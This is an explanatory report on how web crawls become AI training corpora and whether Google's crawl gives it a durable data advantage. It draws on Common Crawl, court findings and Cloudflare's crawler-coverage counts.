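# Whether large technology firms' web-crawl data gives them a lasting advantage in building AI training sets

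## How crawled web pages become training data

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. Developers collect this text with web crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages and follow their links to find more. Google and Microsoft were running crawlers for their search engines long before chatbots like these existed, and they still copy far more of the web than most organisations can. Some people argue that this gives these firms, and perhaps a few others, a lasting lead in assembling training text. Others reply that rivals can match the crawl or do without it, or that the most valuable text lies outside it. The disagreement is partly about how crawled pages become training data. Pages are processed in several stages before a model learns from them, and a firm that is far ahead at one stage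 may not be ahead at the next.

### How a crawler works

Nobody keeps a central register of web pages, as Google points out in its guide to search, so a crawler's operator has to build a list. The crawler starts with seed addresses, which are the addresses of pages the operator already knows about. It fetches each page, extracts the links, adds any new addresses to a queue, and takes the next address from that queue. Site owners can speed this up by publishing a sitemap, a file that lists their pages.

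The queue soon grows longer than any operator can work through, so the order matters. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) describe how their employer, Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of part of the web, sets that order. It draws each monthly fetch list from the database left by the previous crawl and ranks the list by harmonic centrality. A site's score is calculated by counting the links on the shortest path to it from every other site, dividing one by each count, and adding the results, so a site four clicks away adds a quarter. The crawler therefore tends to reach sites near the well-connected middle of the web early, and it may never reach a page on an obscure site.

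Each site also has a fetch budget. According to Google's *Optimize your crawl budget*, capacity and demand determine it. Capacity is the amount of server time that Google's connections may take up. Every site starts with the same low limit, which rises while the server answers promptly and falls when it slows down or returns errors. For Google's search crawler, demand depends on the site's size, how often it changes, and the quality and relevance of its pages compared with those of other sites. Where demand is low, Google fetches little even if the server could handle more.

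Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, has similar limits. By default, it waits a few seconds between requests to the same site, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and it slows down when a server reports trouble. At one request every three seconds, a crawler can fetch 28,800 pages a day from a site, so a site with ten million pages would take nearly a year. Adding machines does not speed this up because the limit applies to each site.

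Pages also change, so crawlers have to fetch them again. Google may return to a news homepage every few minutes but wait a month to revisit a page that has not changed in years. According to Common Crawl (2026), its crawler, CCBot, similarly estimates how fast each page changes and visits stable pages less and less often, which frees capacity for new material. A crawl's page count therefore includes repeat visits. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion, about a third, had addresses not visited in any earlier Common Crawl release.

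Fetching a single page also takes more computing and bandwidth than it used to. Many sites now use scripts to load their text, so Google opens each page in a recent version of its Chrome browser and runs the scripts. According to Google, the median mobile page has grown from 816 kilobytes to 2.3 megabytes and loads more than 60 files. Common Crawl archives the server's response as it arrives, so its copy can be missing text that appears only after a script runs.

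Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may fetch which pages. Disallowing a crawler from a whole site takes two lines, one naming the crawler and one disallowing every address. Nothing enforces the file, but Google and Common Crawl both say that their automatic crawlers obey it. Google's user-triggered fetches generally ignore it. Crawlers cannot reach pages behind a login or a paywall unless the owner lets them in.

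### Crawl, search index and training corpus

Discussions of what Google holds often conflate three different stores of data. The raw crawl contains pages as the crawler fetched them. A search index holds processed pages and ranking signals that a search engine uses to answer queries. A training corpus is text that developers have selected and cleaned to train a model, and it is usually a small part of a raw crawl.

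To build its index, Google groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative page in each group, and records signals such as the page's language, the country its content concerns and how usable it is. It leaves some pages out, often because their quality is low. Google says the index covers hundreds of billions of web pages and takes up well over 100 million gigabytes. It compares the index to the one at the back of a book, with an entry for every word on every page it indexes.

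That figure describes a search index, not a training set. An index records which pages contain a word such as "derailleur", which is of little use for teaching a model to write. Developers need the text of the pages themselves, and they select pages by different standards than a search engine does. Google's search business and its AI training are linked through the raw crawl, which Google collects before it builds the index. Google says it may reuse crawled data to spare sites from repeat requests, and it mentions training Gemini as one of the uses.

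Extracting plain text from crawled web pages greatly reduces the amount of data, even before low-quality pages are removed. Common Crawl's August 2026 release holds 84.78 tebibytes of compressed raw pages (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The plain text that Common Crawl extracts from those pages comes to 5.84 tebibytes, roughly a fifteenth. The rest is mostly page code and scripts.

### One page from fetch to corpus

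Suppose a bicycle mechanic publishes a 900-word English article on adjusting gears. A cycling forum links to it. CCBot finds the link, sees no rule in robots.txt against crawling the page, and fetches it. The server's full response goes into the archive.

The next step is text extraction, in which software separates the article from the page's menu, cookie notice, adverts and comments. Common Crawl supplies one extracted version, but corpus builders can also run their own extractor on the raw files. The choice matters because a crude extractor leaves menu items in the text, and an aggressive one deletes parts of the article, such as the table of gear ratios.

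A small classifier then labels each page's language. It works well for English but much less well for languages with little text online, where a wrong label can drop a page from the only corpus it belongs in. In early 2026, Common Crawl and three partner organisations released CommonLID, a test set for language identification. It contains over 350,000 lines of web text in 109 languages, according to Common Crawl's *About* page.

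Deduplication removes copies. The mechanic's article may exist in a printer-friendly version, on a mirror of the site, and on a dozen pages that copied it without permission. Software finds exact copies by comparing short numerical fingerprints of the text, and near-copies by checking how many word sequences two pages share. Repeated text wastes computation and makes a model more likely to memorise passages word for word. Google Search keeps alternate versions on record in case one suits a particular searcher, whereas a corpus builder deletes them.

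The remaining pages go through a quality filter, a rule or small model that selects which ones to keep. A rule might reject pages that are very short or repeat the same line many times. A model might score each page on how closely it resembles text that people have judged good. Common Crawl now distributes labels of this kind, produced by IBM's GneissWeb project, and says they let users pick out high-quality pages or pages on medicine, education or technology. Corpora built from the same crawl differ in how they filter it, and the number of pages they keep varies widely. Paris and colleagues list nine corpora that draw on Common Crawl and describe them as competing on filtering.

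If the gear article survives, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units of text that a model reads. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, describe tokens as common sequences of characters, which need not match whole words. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the article becomes about 1,200 tokens in a corpus that may hold trillions. In training, the model repeatedly predicts a token from the tokens around it, usually only those before it, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the right answer more likely.

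Paris and colleagues observe that no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. Coverage, the share of a stated set of web addresses that a crawler has fetched in a stated period, therefore limits what any corpus built from the crawl can contain. Corpus builders may or may not reach that limit in practice.

### The main crawlers and what they are for

Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) gives an idea of which crawlers are fetching web pages. Cloudflare can count requests by crawler because its network sits between many websites and their visitors. Each crawler's share of requests includes repeat visits, so it does not measure how many different pages the crawler has fetched.

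| Crawler | Owner | Use of the pages | Share of AI and search crawler traffic, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | Google | Search and AI | 39% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | AI training | 11.7% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | AI training | 9.9% |
| Bingbot | Microsoft | Search and AI | 9.3% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Mainly AI training | 7.5% |
| Applebot | Apple | Search features and AI training | 1.5% |
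| CCBot | Common Crawl | Public archive | Outside the top 15 |

Googlebot and Bingbot are mixed-use crawlers, so a page they fetch once can serve both a search index and AI. Cloudflare contrasts them with the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, because those companies run separate bots for separate purposes. Anthropic, for instance, has Claude-SearchBot as well as ClaudeBot, which specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists as its training crawler. Applebot is also mixed-use. Apple uses the pages it collects both for search in Siri and Spotlight and for training models, though site owners can refuse training through a separate setting.

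Google also has a setting of this type, a line in robots.txt called Google-Extended, which controls what the company may do with pages after fetching them. The name leads people to mistake it for another crawler, but Google fetches the pages with its ordinary crawlers either way. A site owner can therefore keep pages out of Gemini's training and stay in Google Search, but must still let Googlebot fetch them to stay in Search.

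OpenAI lets sites set separate permissions for GPTBot, its training crawler, and OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler. If a site admits both, OpenAI may use one crawl for both training and search.

CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, is unusual because Common Crawl does not train a chatbot or run a search engine. Other people download the pages it collects and use them for their own purposes.

### Common Crawl

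Gil Elbaz, who had earlier co-founded a company that Google bought, set up Common Crawl in 2007 so that researchers without their own crawling infrastructure could work with web-scale data. It has collected pages since 2008. Common Crawl says that it has about 18 staff, that most of its money comes from the Elbaz family's foundation, and that Amazon hosts its files for free download.

Common Crawl publishes a new release about once a month. Those it announced between July 2025 and August 2026 contained between 1.97 billion and 2.61 billion pages each. The whole archive exceeds 10 petabytes and, according to Common Crawl, 300 billion pages. That total is not directly comparable to Google's "hundreds of billions", because it adds up many years of releases and counts a page again each time CCBot came back to it, while Google's figure describes a single index at one moment. Common Crawl calls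 the archive a sample of the web and says that it generally takes a random selection of a site's pages.

Even so, this sample has been the main openly available source of training text. OpenAI reported in 2020 that most of the training tokens for GPT-3 came from filtered Common Crawl data. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of it. Google has the largest crawl of all, but its researchers used Common Crawl to build two well-known corpora, C4 in 2019 and MADLAD-400 in 2023. This does not show that Google had no use for its private crawl, since published research benefits from a corpus that outsiders can rebuild. A count like Mozilla's has become hard to repeat. Stoltz and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had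 constructed its dataset.

### Training and grounding

A web page can influence a chatbot's answer through training or grounding. In training, the page is part of the corpus used to adjust the model's weights. Once training ends, the model has no copy of the page to look up, only whatever traces the page left in the weights, which contain nothing from pages published later. In grounding, software retrieves relevant pages when a user asks a question and gives their text to the model along with the question, without changing the weights. Google recommends grounding for recent events and for answers that need to cite their sources.

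Grounding depends on a fresh, well-ranked search index, so a firm that owns a search engine has an evident head start in grounding. That doesn't show that the firm has better training data. A chatbot that correctly reports this morning's election result may have been trained on a corpus no better than its competitors'. Grounding and training are easy to confuse partly because their controls overlap. Google-Extended covers both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers.

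### When a large crawl is a durable advantage

A large crawl gives a firm a durable advantage in training data if four conditions hold together:

1. The firm has more pages than its rivals, or better ones.
2. The extra pages improve the models that train on them.
3. Rivals cannot get those pages, or replace them with something as good, at a cost they could bear.
4. The gap lasts.

The advantage fails if any one of these conditions fails. A firm might hold ten times as many pages as Common Crawl but gain nothing because the extra pages are duplicates and spam that any corpus builder would delete. Or the extra pages might be excellent, but a competitor might license the same material from the publishers. A firm could also lose a real lead within a few years if site owners blocked its crawler or a court ordered it to share what it had collected.

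People who speak of a "data moat" usually mean a lead that rivals cannot afford to close, so they have all four conditions in mind, even when their evidence concerns only one. For example, the size of Google's index is weak evidence that Google has more pages, because an index differs so much from a crawl, and it doesn't show whether training on those pages would improve a model.

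## Three views of what a large crawl is worth

Cloudflare and several publishers think Google's crawl gives it a lasting advantage in AI, and the UK's competition regulator partly agrees. Google disputes this, as do some investors, economists and even critics of Google, who think rivals can match the crawl or that other things matter more. A third view is that the scarce data lies outside the general crawl, in usage logs, video libraries, licensed archives and work that AI developers pay people to produce. Some people combine parts of these views.

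### The crawl as a lasting advantage

Many publishers depend on visitors from search engines, and Google handles about 90% of searches in the UK. Palmieri and Hufnagel, in *Google's AI advantage*, published in January 2026, build their case on this dependence. Both work on policy at Cloudflare. In outline, they argue that:

1. Sites cannot afford to refuse Googlebot, because they would lose their visitors from Google Search.
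2. Sites can afford to refuse crawlers that send them few visitors, and many do.
3. Googlebot collects pages for AI as well as search, so Google gets pages that other AI developers cannot, and has little reason to pay for them.
4. Other developers must therefore pay for those pages or go without, for as long as Google dominates search.

They conclude that Google is turning its monopoly in search into an unfair advantage in AI. That conclusion also depends on the extra pages being useful. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, claimed they are in a post that PPC Land (2026) quoted: "Most data wins in AI." His post gave figures for how much of the web each company sees, but not for how much the extra pages improve a model.

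Publishers care most about payment. The Daily Mail Group, the Guardian and the News Media Association have all backed Cloudflare's proposal that Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, which would let a site admit one and refuse or charge the other. The columnist Parmy Olson points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and others spend hundreds of millions of dollars on licences from publishers, while Google gets its pages free. She suggests that this may have helped Google catch up after ChatGPT's launch surprised it. Google replies that the market is more competitive than ever and that regulators risk stifling innovation. Olson's suggestion also doesn't explain why Google fell behind when it already had its enormous crawl.

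The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepts much of the reasoning about dependence. In its January 2026 proposals, quoted by Palmieri and Hufnagel, it wrote that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl them for search, and that Google can use their content for AI-generated results "in a way that its competitors cannot match". Those results rely heavily on grounding, so the CMA's remark only partly supports a claim about training data. The CMA also declined to propose separate crawlers, preferring to make Google offer publishers better controls.

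The claim that sites cannot refuse Google is weaker for training than for search features, because sites can refuse training through Google-Extended. Palmieri and Hufnagel reply that Cloudflare's customers say this and similar settings have failed to prevent uses that publishers cannot control. Because Googlebot fetches the pages anyway, a site has to trust Google to respect its choice. Olson adds that Google revealed in court that, because of how the company is organised, it trains AI on content even from sites that have opted out. These complaints about the setting are reasonable, but the argument about training still depends on how many sites don't use Google-Extended or use it without effect.

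Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this debate. It sells AI Crawl Control, a tool for blocking AI crawlers, and in July 2025 it launched a service that lets sites charge AI crawlers for each page. Neither is much use against Googlebot, because a site that blocks it disappears from Google's search results. If regulators made Google run a separate AI crawler, Cloudflare's customers could block that crawler or charge it. Cloudflare's figures may still be right, but they come from traffic on its own network, and it is using them to argue for a rule that would help it sell its products.

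### Why a crawling lead might last

A large crawl is expensive, but Google pays for its crawl mainly to support search advertising, so using the same pages to train Gemini adds little to the cost of collecting them. A company that crawls only for training has to recover the whole cost from its models. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* names cost as a key reason why Google's search index is so much larger than Microsoft's. The institute, a technology policy centre, notes that most of the expense lies in deciding which pages to fetch, then fetching and indexing them, rather than in obtaining a list of addresses.

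Google also has better information about where to send its crawler. Common Crawl ranks sites by links, but Google can also see what people search for and which results they open. Suppose a guide to repairing an old gear hub has almost no links, but cyclists keep finding it through Google and reading it. Common Crawl might never reach it, while Google would have good reason to keep it indexed and check it for changes.

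Google uses data from its users to decide which sites to crawl, in what order and how often, according to a passage in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* from the judgment in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) equates the amount of user data Google gets in 13 months with what Bing gets in more than 17 years.

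The result is a feedback loop, often called a data flywheel. More searchers give Google better information about pages, which helps it improve its results and attract more searchers. The court found good evidence of this loop in search. It is less clear whether the loop extends to AI training, because the pages that searchers open are not necessarily the most useful for training a model. For example, a page of bus times may get thousands of clicks but contain almost nothing useful for training.

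Website owners can strengthen the loop. Crawling uses their server capacity, so they tolerate it more from a search engine that sends them a lot of visitors. *Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines*, which reproduces part of a filing from the case, reports that Mikhail Parakhin, then at Microsoft, testified to this effect. The benefit a site gets from a small search engine often doesn't justify the load on its servers, and many owners prohibit the crawling.

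Old copies of pages could be a further advantage. The Next Web reports that aggressive scraping for AI began around 2023, and publishers have since raced to wall off their content. A company that copied their sites in 2021 may have text that a newcomer would now need to license. It is unclear how much this helps Google. Google trains Gemini on a dataset called Google Common Corpus, which draws on a store of web documents called Docjoins. An internal document quoted by the District Court describes the main part of Docjoins as pages that Googlebot visited "in the last few months". This doesn't sound like an archive of the older web, although Google may keep one elsewhere. Common Crawl's free archive does include older copies.

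### Matching the crawl, or doing without it

Some people doubt that a large crawl is a lasting advantage because they think rivals can collect enough pages themselves. Others doubt it because they think the extra pages add little, or that a company can build a good AI product without crawling at all.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no search engine when they began training models, and both now run large crawlers. By Cloudflare's own count, their training crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, each reached more than half as many different pages as Googlebot over two months. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to permission, because Cloudflare's customers block Bingbot far less often than GPTBot or ClaudeBot, yet Bingbot reached fewer pages than either. Microsoft evidently chose to crawl less or had less capacity, so being allowed on most sites did not by itself give it a lead.

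In *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, the economist Sharma (2025) argues that other companies can replicate Google's search index, though he thinks the court treated Google too leniently. He points out that OpenAI built ChatGPT without access to Google's index or data, and that Microsoft, Brave and OpenAI have built or are building their own indexes. He also cites a 2020 CMA report that estimated Bing's index at about a fifth the size of Google's, although the court had found Bing's search quality comparable on desktop computers.

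The ChatGPT example is the most relevant to training because it shows that a company could build a leading model without Google's data, though OpenAI might still have benefited from having it. OpenAI's Nick Turley told the court that the company wanted to answer 80% of queries from its own index, and that the remaining 20% were much harder because they often needed obscure sources. OpenAI might not know that those sources existed. Turley was talking about search, but a training crawler also can't fetch a page without its address.

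A search index is also harder to build than a training crawl because it has to be fresh and well ranked. Common Crawl runs its crawl with a small staff and gives the pages away, so a developer can start with a large body of text before paying for its own crawling.

Rich companies can also buy some of what they cannot crawl. The District Court noted that OpenAI had recently raised $40 billion in new capital. Licences costing $400 million would use 1% of that. This would be a real disadvantage against a competitor that pays nothing, but OpenAI could bear it, while a university or a small start-up could not. The claim that Google has a data moat is therefore more convincing when the rival is a newcomer with little money.

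Google argued in court largely from results, with witnesses who described AI as fiercely competitive and said that newcomers such as DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok, had quickly produced some of the strongest models. If Google's crawl were decisive, its models should have been clearly ahead, but in September 2025 the court found that they had no distinct advantage on technical benchmarks. Google was trying to avoid sharing data with rivals, so it had an interest in making the data seem unimportant. A crawl might also give a company a smaller benefit that is offset by poorer training methods or lower spending on computing.

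### Diminishing returns to data

Another objection is that each addition to a large dataset tends to cost more and help less. Casado and Lauten (2019) made a version of this argument in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. They worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and were advising start-ups that sold software to businesses. Many of these start-ups expected their growing stores of data to keep competitors away.

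Casado and Lauten distinguish network effects from scale effects. Telephones have a network effect because each new owner is another person the others can call. More data may improve a company's product, but this is a scale effect, and it can weaken as the dataset grows. The first examples are easy to collect and apply to most customers. Later examples are harder to find, and they either repeat what the company already has or apply to only a few cases. Some of the old data also goes out of date, and the company has to spend more to keep the whole collection fresh.

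Their main example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders. Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs measured how many kinds of enquiry a growing collection of past questions would cover. Coverage levelled off at about 40%. Many of the other enquiries were messy questions that customers asked only once, so collecting more of them did not help the chatbot answer new ones. A competitor starting from nothing could catch up by approaching the same limit.

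A general language model might not reach its limit so early, because people ask it about almost anything and unusual material is a larger part of what it needs. The court noted that language models are reasonably accurate about things that appear often in their training data but do poorly on lesser-known information. Obscure pages could therefore be valuable. But the training data may need to mention a fact several times before a model can recall it reliably, so a larger crawl that adds a single mention might make little difference.

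Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who testified for the government, described one corpus whose builders had kept only 0.14% of the open data they started with. This could suggest that selection matters far more than volume, as a skeptic of large crawls might argue. But strict selection could also make volume more important, since a crawl ten times as large might contain ten times as many pages good enough to keep. The figure alone isn't enough to decide between these views, because the extra pages may be worse on average or duplicate ones that a smaller crawl already has.

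### Computing power, skill and open models

Other economists look for the advantage in what a company needs besides data. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj draw on the economist David Teece's idea of complementary assets, the things a company needs to turn an invention into a profitable product. A drug company, for instance, needs factories and regulatory expertise as well as a molecule. If only a few companies control such assets, they can keep newcomers out even when everyone understands the underlying technology.

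Azoulay and colleagues name six assets for AI models: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve models to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, large quantities of non-public training data, and feedback from users. They do not include a crawl of the public web, though they recognise that gathering and cleaning public text costs money. Computing costs much more than licensing. They cite Meta's plan to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would cost roughly $10 billion at retail prices. They also stress craft knowledge, such as how to set up a long training run and what to do when it goes wrong, which researchers learn largely by doing.

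Their paper supports the claim that the crawl is a minor asset, but they still expect a few large companies to dominate the market because those companies control so many of the other assets. Google could be one of them even if Googlebot contributed nothing.

A company can also avoid needing a crawl by building on someone else's model. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked online, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that, by the end of that year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Perplexity, which makes an AI answer engine, further trains models that companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have already trained. It was valued at $9 billion in December 2024, according to the court. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, a more recent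 economic paper, also credits open models with substantially lowering barriers to entry.

Perplexity's use of models published by Meta and DeepSeek is good evidence that a company can enter the AI business without crawling the web. It is weaker evidence that crawls don't matter, because Meta and DeepSeek still had to get their training text from somewhere. Instead of depending on a crawl, Perplexity depends on other companies publishing their models, and those companies could stop.

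The advantage from special training data can also spread to competitors. From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* uses the first version of ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI had used human feedback to give it a helpful conversational style, and competitors had nothing like it. Then users posted ChatGPT's answers across the web, where anyone's crawler could collect them. A chatbot's success therefore gives imitators more to learn from, whereas a social network's success makes a copy harder to launch, because people want to be where their friends are.

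### Scarce data outside the crawl

If several companies can fetch the same public pages, those pages cannot give any one of them a lasting advantage. A durable lead would have to come from data that its owner can withhold. This includes first-party data that a company collects through its products, such as search logs, chatbot conversations and videos uploaded to YouTube. It also includes archives that publishers release only under licence and material that developers pay experts to write. On this view, Google may well have a data advantage, but it comes more from YouTube and its other products than from Googlebot, so requiring separate crawlers for search and AI would leave that advantage largely intact.

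Casado and Lauten make an exception for proprietary data, citing Equifax and LexisNexis, which have used their own collections to dominate their markets for decades. They think such data protects a company most when there are few sources or the sources are reluctant to supply more than one buyer. Azoulay and colleagues also expect non-public data to help established companies.

The licensing deals that Olson describes offer some support. Companies with capable crawlers are paying hundreds of millions of dollars for publishers' content, so they presumably want something crawling doesn't give them. They may want permission rather than scarce text. Azoulay and colleagues note that the law on training with copyrighted material is unsettled and that a licence reduces the risk of being sued. A company might therefore pay for articles its crawler could fetch.

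Search logs, which record queries and clicks, appear to be less useful as training data than one might expect. According to the District Court, Google considered using them in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its base Gemini models, but decided that the benefits were not worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said that their companies did not use such records to train base models either. Google's search team does use some "Search data" in post-training, a later stage that teaches a model particular tasks, to help produce the AI summaries in search results. The government never established what that data was or how much it mattered. Even if the logs are not good training text, they may still be very valuable to Google for choosing which pages to crawl, as described above.

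Chatbot conversations could be more useful, because they show where a model's answers went wrong. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. If user feedback matters most, OpenAI was in the better position at that time, even though it had no well-known search engine. Azoulay and colleagues think it is too early to say whether such feedback will produce a lead that grows with use.

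Licensed data is often available to any buyer. Google receives feeds from X, Instagram and TikTok, as well as sports scores and flight data. The court declined to make Google share these because the government had not shown that competitors couldn't get such data on ordinary commercial terms, and the available evidence suggested they could. Microsoft had made hundreds of agreements for structured data by 2020. Any developer with enough money can also commission new data. Both kinds of data favour rich companies over poor ones, but they don't obviously favour Google over OpenAI. The argument for scarce data is stronger for material on a platform whose owner also trains models, since that owner can refuse to sell it.

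### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about things researchers could measure, at least in principle, such as how many useful pages Googlebot reaches that competitors cannot. That number depends heavily on the competitor, because Cloudflare's figures show a modest gap between Googlebot and GPTBot and a very large one between Googlebot and CCBot. It also depends on why the gap exists, since more spending might close it if the other companies have chosen to crawl less, but not if sites are refusing their crawlers.

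The most direct test of whether the extra pages improve a model would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on the best text from a crawl the size of Google's and one on the best text from a smaller crawl, and compare them. If the first model were clearly better, that would support Cloudflare's case, provided that the smaller crawl's owner could not close the gap with licensed or commissioned data.

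Google's lead in training data also depends on how many sites admit Googlebot while refusing other training crawlers, and how many of those use Google-Extended. If many do and Google respects the setting, its lead would shrink even if Googlebot still fetched more pages than any other crawler. Courts and regulators could also change these figures by giving sites more control or competitors more data.

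For data outside the crawl, the main unknown is how much the owner keeps for its own models and how much competitors can buy or reproduce. Researchers can also compare Google's models with those of companies with smaller crawls. If Google's are consistently better, researchers would still have to separate the effect of the crawl from the effects of computing power, skill and YouTube. If they are no better, any benefit from the crawl must be small enough for competitors to offset in other ways.

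## How much more of the web the largest crawlers see

Cloudflare has published two counts of how many different pages each crawler reaches, covering consecutive periods of about two months each. Googlebot reached the most pages in both, with 3.2 times as many as OpenAI's GPTBot in the first count and 1.76 times as many in the second.

### Cloudflare's two counts

For the first count, Cloudflare looked at successful requests for HTML, the format of ordinary web pages, in October and November 2025. Googlebot reached 11.6% of the unique pages in the sample and GPTBot reached 3.6%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*. These figures count each page once, however often the crawler returns to it, unlike the traffic shares given earlier.

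Palmieri and Hufnagel reported the second count, which covered the two months before 30 January 2026. Googlebot reached about 8% of the sampled addresses. They gave the other crawlers' results as ratios of Googlebot's reach to theirs, so the table's shares for those crawlers in that period are 8% divided by each ratio.

| Crawler | Share of pages, Oct–Nov 2025 | Googlebot's lead | Share of pages, two months to 30 Jan 2026 | Googlebot's lead |
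|---|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 11.6% | | 8% | |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 2.4% | 4.8 times | 4.7% | 1.70 times |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 3.6% | 3.2 times | 4.5% | 1.76 times |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 2.4% | 4.8 times | 2.7% | 2.99 times |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 2.6% | 4.5 times | 2.5% | 3.26 times |
| PerplexityBot | 0.06% | 190 times | 0.05% | 167 times |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | not given | | 0.01% | 714 times |

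A company's size is a poor guide to how much of the web it crawls. In the second count, Googlebot reached about 5 times as many pages as Amazon's crawler and 15 times as many as Apple's. Anthropic and OpenAI, both much younger companies, came closer to Google's total than Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Apple did. Any advantage here would belong to Google rather than to large technology firms in general.

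### Why the lead over GPTBot shrank

Cloudflare has given inconsistent figures for the size of the lead. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, was using the 3.2 figure in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google gathers triple OpenAI's AI data through its search monopoly*. PPC Land quotes him repeating it on 30 January 2026, although Cloudflare's blog was by then giving 1.76. His number for OpenAI matches the autumn count, so he was probably using the older data.

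Googlebot's share fell by about 30%, which alone would have cut the lead to 2.2 times. GPTBot's share rose by about 25%, which alone would have cut it to about 2.6 times.

Googlebot's lead shrank against every major rival, by about a quarter against Bingbot and nearly two thirds against ClaudeBot, while Bingbot's own share barely changed. Having more addresses that no crawler ever visits in the second sample would not explain this, because it would have lowered every crawler's share without changing the ratios between them. The most likely explanation is that Googlebot covered somewhat fewer pages while the AI companies' crawlers covered more. Cloudflare may also have changed what it counted, since its first count covered HTML pages and its second covered "unique URLs", which could include other files.

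Swings of this size are normal. Cloudflare (2025) reported that Googlebot made just under 2.5% of all HTML requests at the start of 2025, 11% in late April and 5% at the end of the year. ClaudeBot's crawling doubled in the first half of the year, then fell most of the way back. These figures are for requests, including repeat visits to the same pages, but a crawler whose traffic changes so much is unlikely to reach a steady number of pages. The ranking of AI companies' crawlers can change within a month. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's compilation of Cloudflare data, shows ClaudeBot ahead of GPTBot in April 2026 and behind it in May.

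Googlebot's lead also varies by region. In October 2025, it made about eight times as many requests as GPTBot to sites with owners in Oceania, but less than three times as many to sites with owners in Asia and Africa. This variation, which a single worldwide ratio doesn't show, could matter for training models in languages that have little text online.

### Later figures

In mid-2026, Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear estimated in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google had access to "about 2x more information" than leading AI companies. They did not give a period or a method, and the phrase could mean twice or three times as much. Twice as much would be close to the January count. They also reported that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, which gives no sign that Google's rivals have lost interest in crawling.

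The lead may have narrowed further since then. *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings can block Googlebot on sites that block AI training. Before that date, almost no site blocked Googlebot completely. If many sites keep the new defaults, Googlebot's coverage will fall and earlier counts will be out of date.

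The other change helps OpenAI. In October, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it was working with OpenAI to help AI find useful content and keep up with changes with fewer wasted requests. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot* that Cloudflare credits its signals with helping OpenAI index hundreds of millions of new pages. That is a substantial number compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in a monthly Common Crawl release. The pilot was for ChatGPT's search feature, not for training. But OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes on sites that admit both of its crawlers, so some of these pages could end up in a training corpus. The pilot also suggests that part of Google's lead came from knowing page addresses that OpenAI didn't, and that another company that sees web traffic can supply them.

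### What the counts leave out

Cloudflare can only count visits to sites that use its network. These sites make up more than 20% of the web, according to Weiss and colleagues, but they may not be typical. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers by default on newly added domains. Sites elsewhere have no such default, so GPTBot and ClaudeBot may have better access to them, and Cloudflare's ratios may overstate Google's lead on the web as a whole.

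The 92% of addresses that Googlebot missed come from a sample that Cloudflare observed on its network, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the whole web Googlebot misses. Many addresses are also of little interest to any crawler. An online shop can generate thousands of them for the same list of shoes, sorted by price, colour or size, and nobody would want them all in a training corpus.

Two months is also a short time. If Googlebot fetched a page in September and returned in February, the page would count as missed in both periods even though Google had a copy throughout. This probably affects Googlebot more than a newer crawler, because Google has had longer to learn which pages rarely change.

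The sampling method could also matter, and Cloudflare has not described it in detail. Suppose it sampled one request in a hundred. A page that Googlebot fetched ten times would have about a 10% chance of being counted for Googlebot, while a page that GPTBot fetched once would have a 1% chance of being counted for GPTBot. The sample would then exaggerate the lead of whichever crawler revisits pages more. If Cloudflare instead chose a set of pages and checked every visit to them, it would avoid this problem.

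Finally, a long article and an almost empty page each count as one page, so we can't tell from the counts how much useful text Google has that others lack.

### Common Crawl and the size of Google's index

The 714-fold gap between Googlebot and CCBot is hard to reconcile with Common Crawl's page counts. Paris and colleagues report that each monthly release contains 2 to 3 billion addresses. If Googlebot reached 714 times as many across the whole web, it would have fetched at least 1.4 trillion different addresses in two months, or about 270,000 per second.

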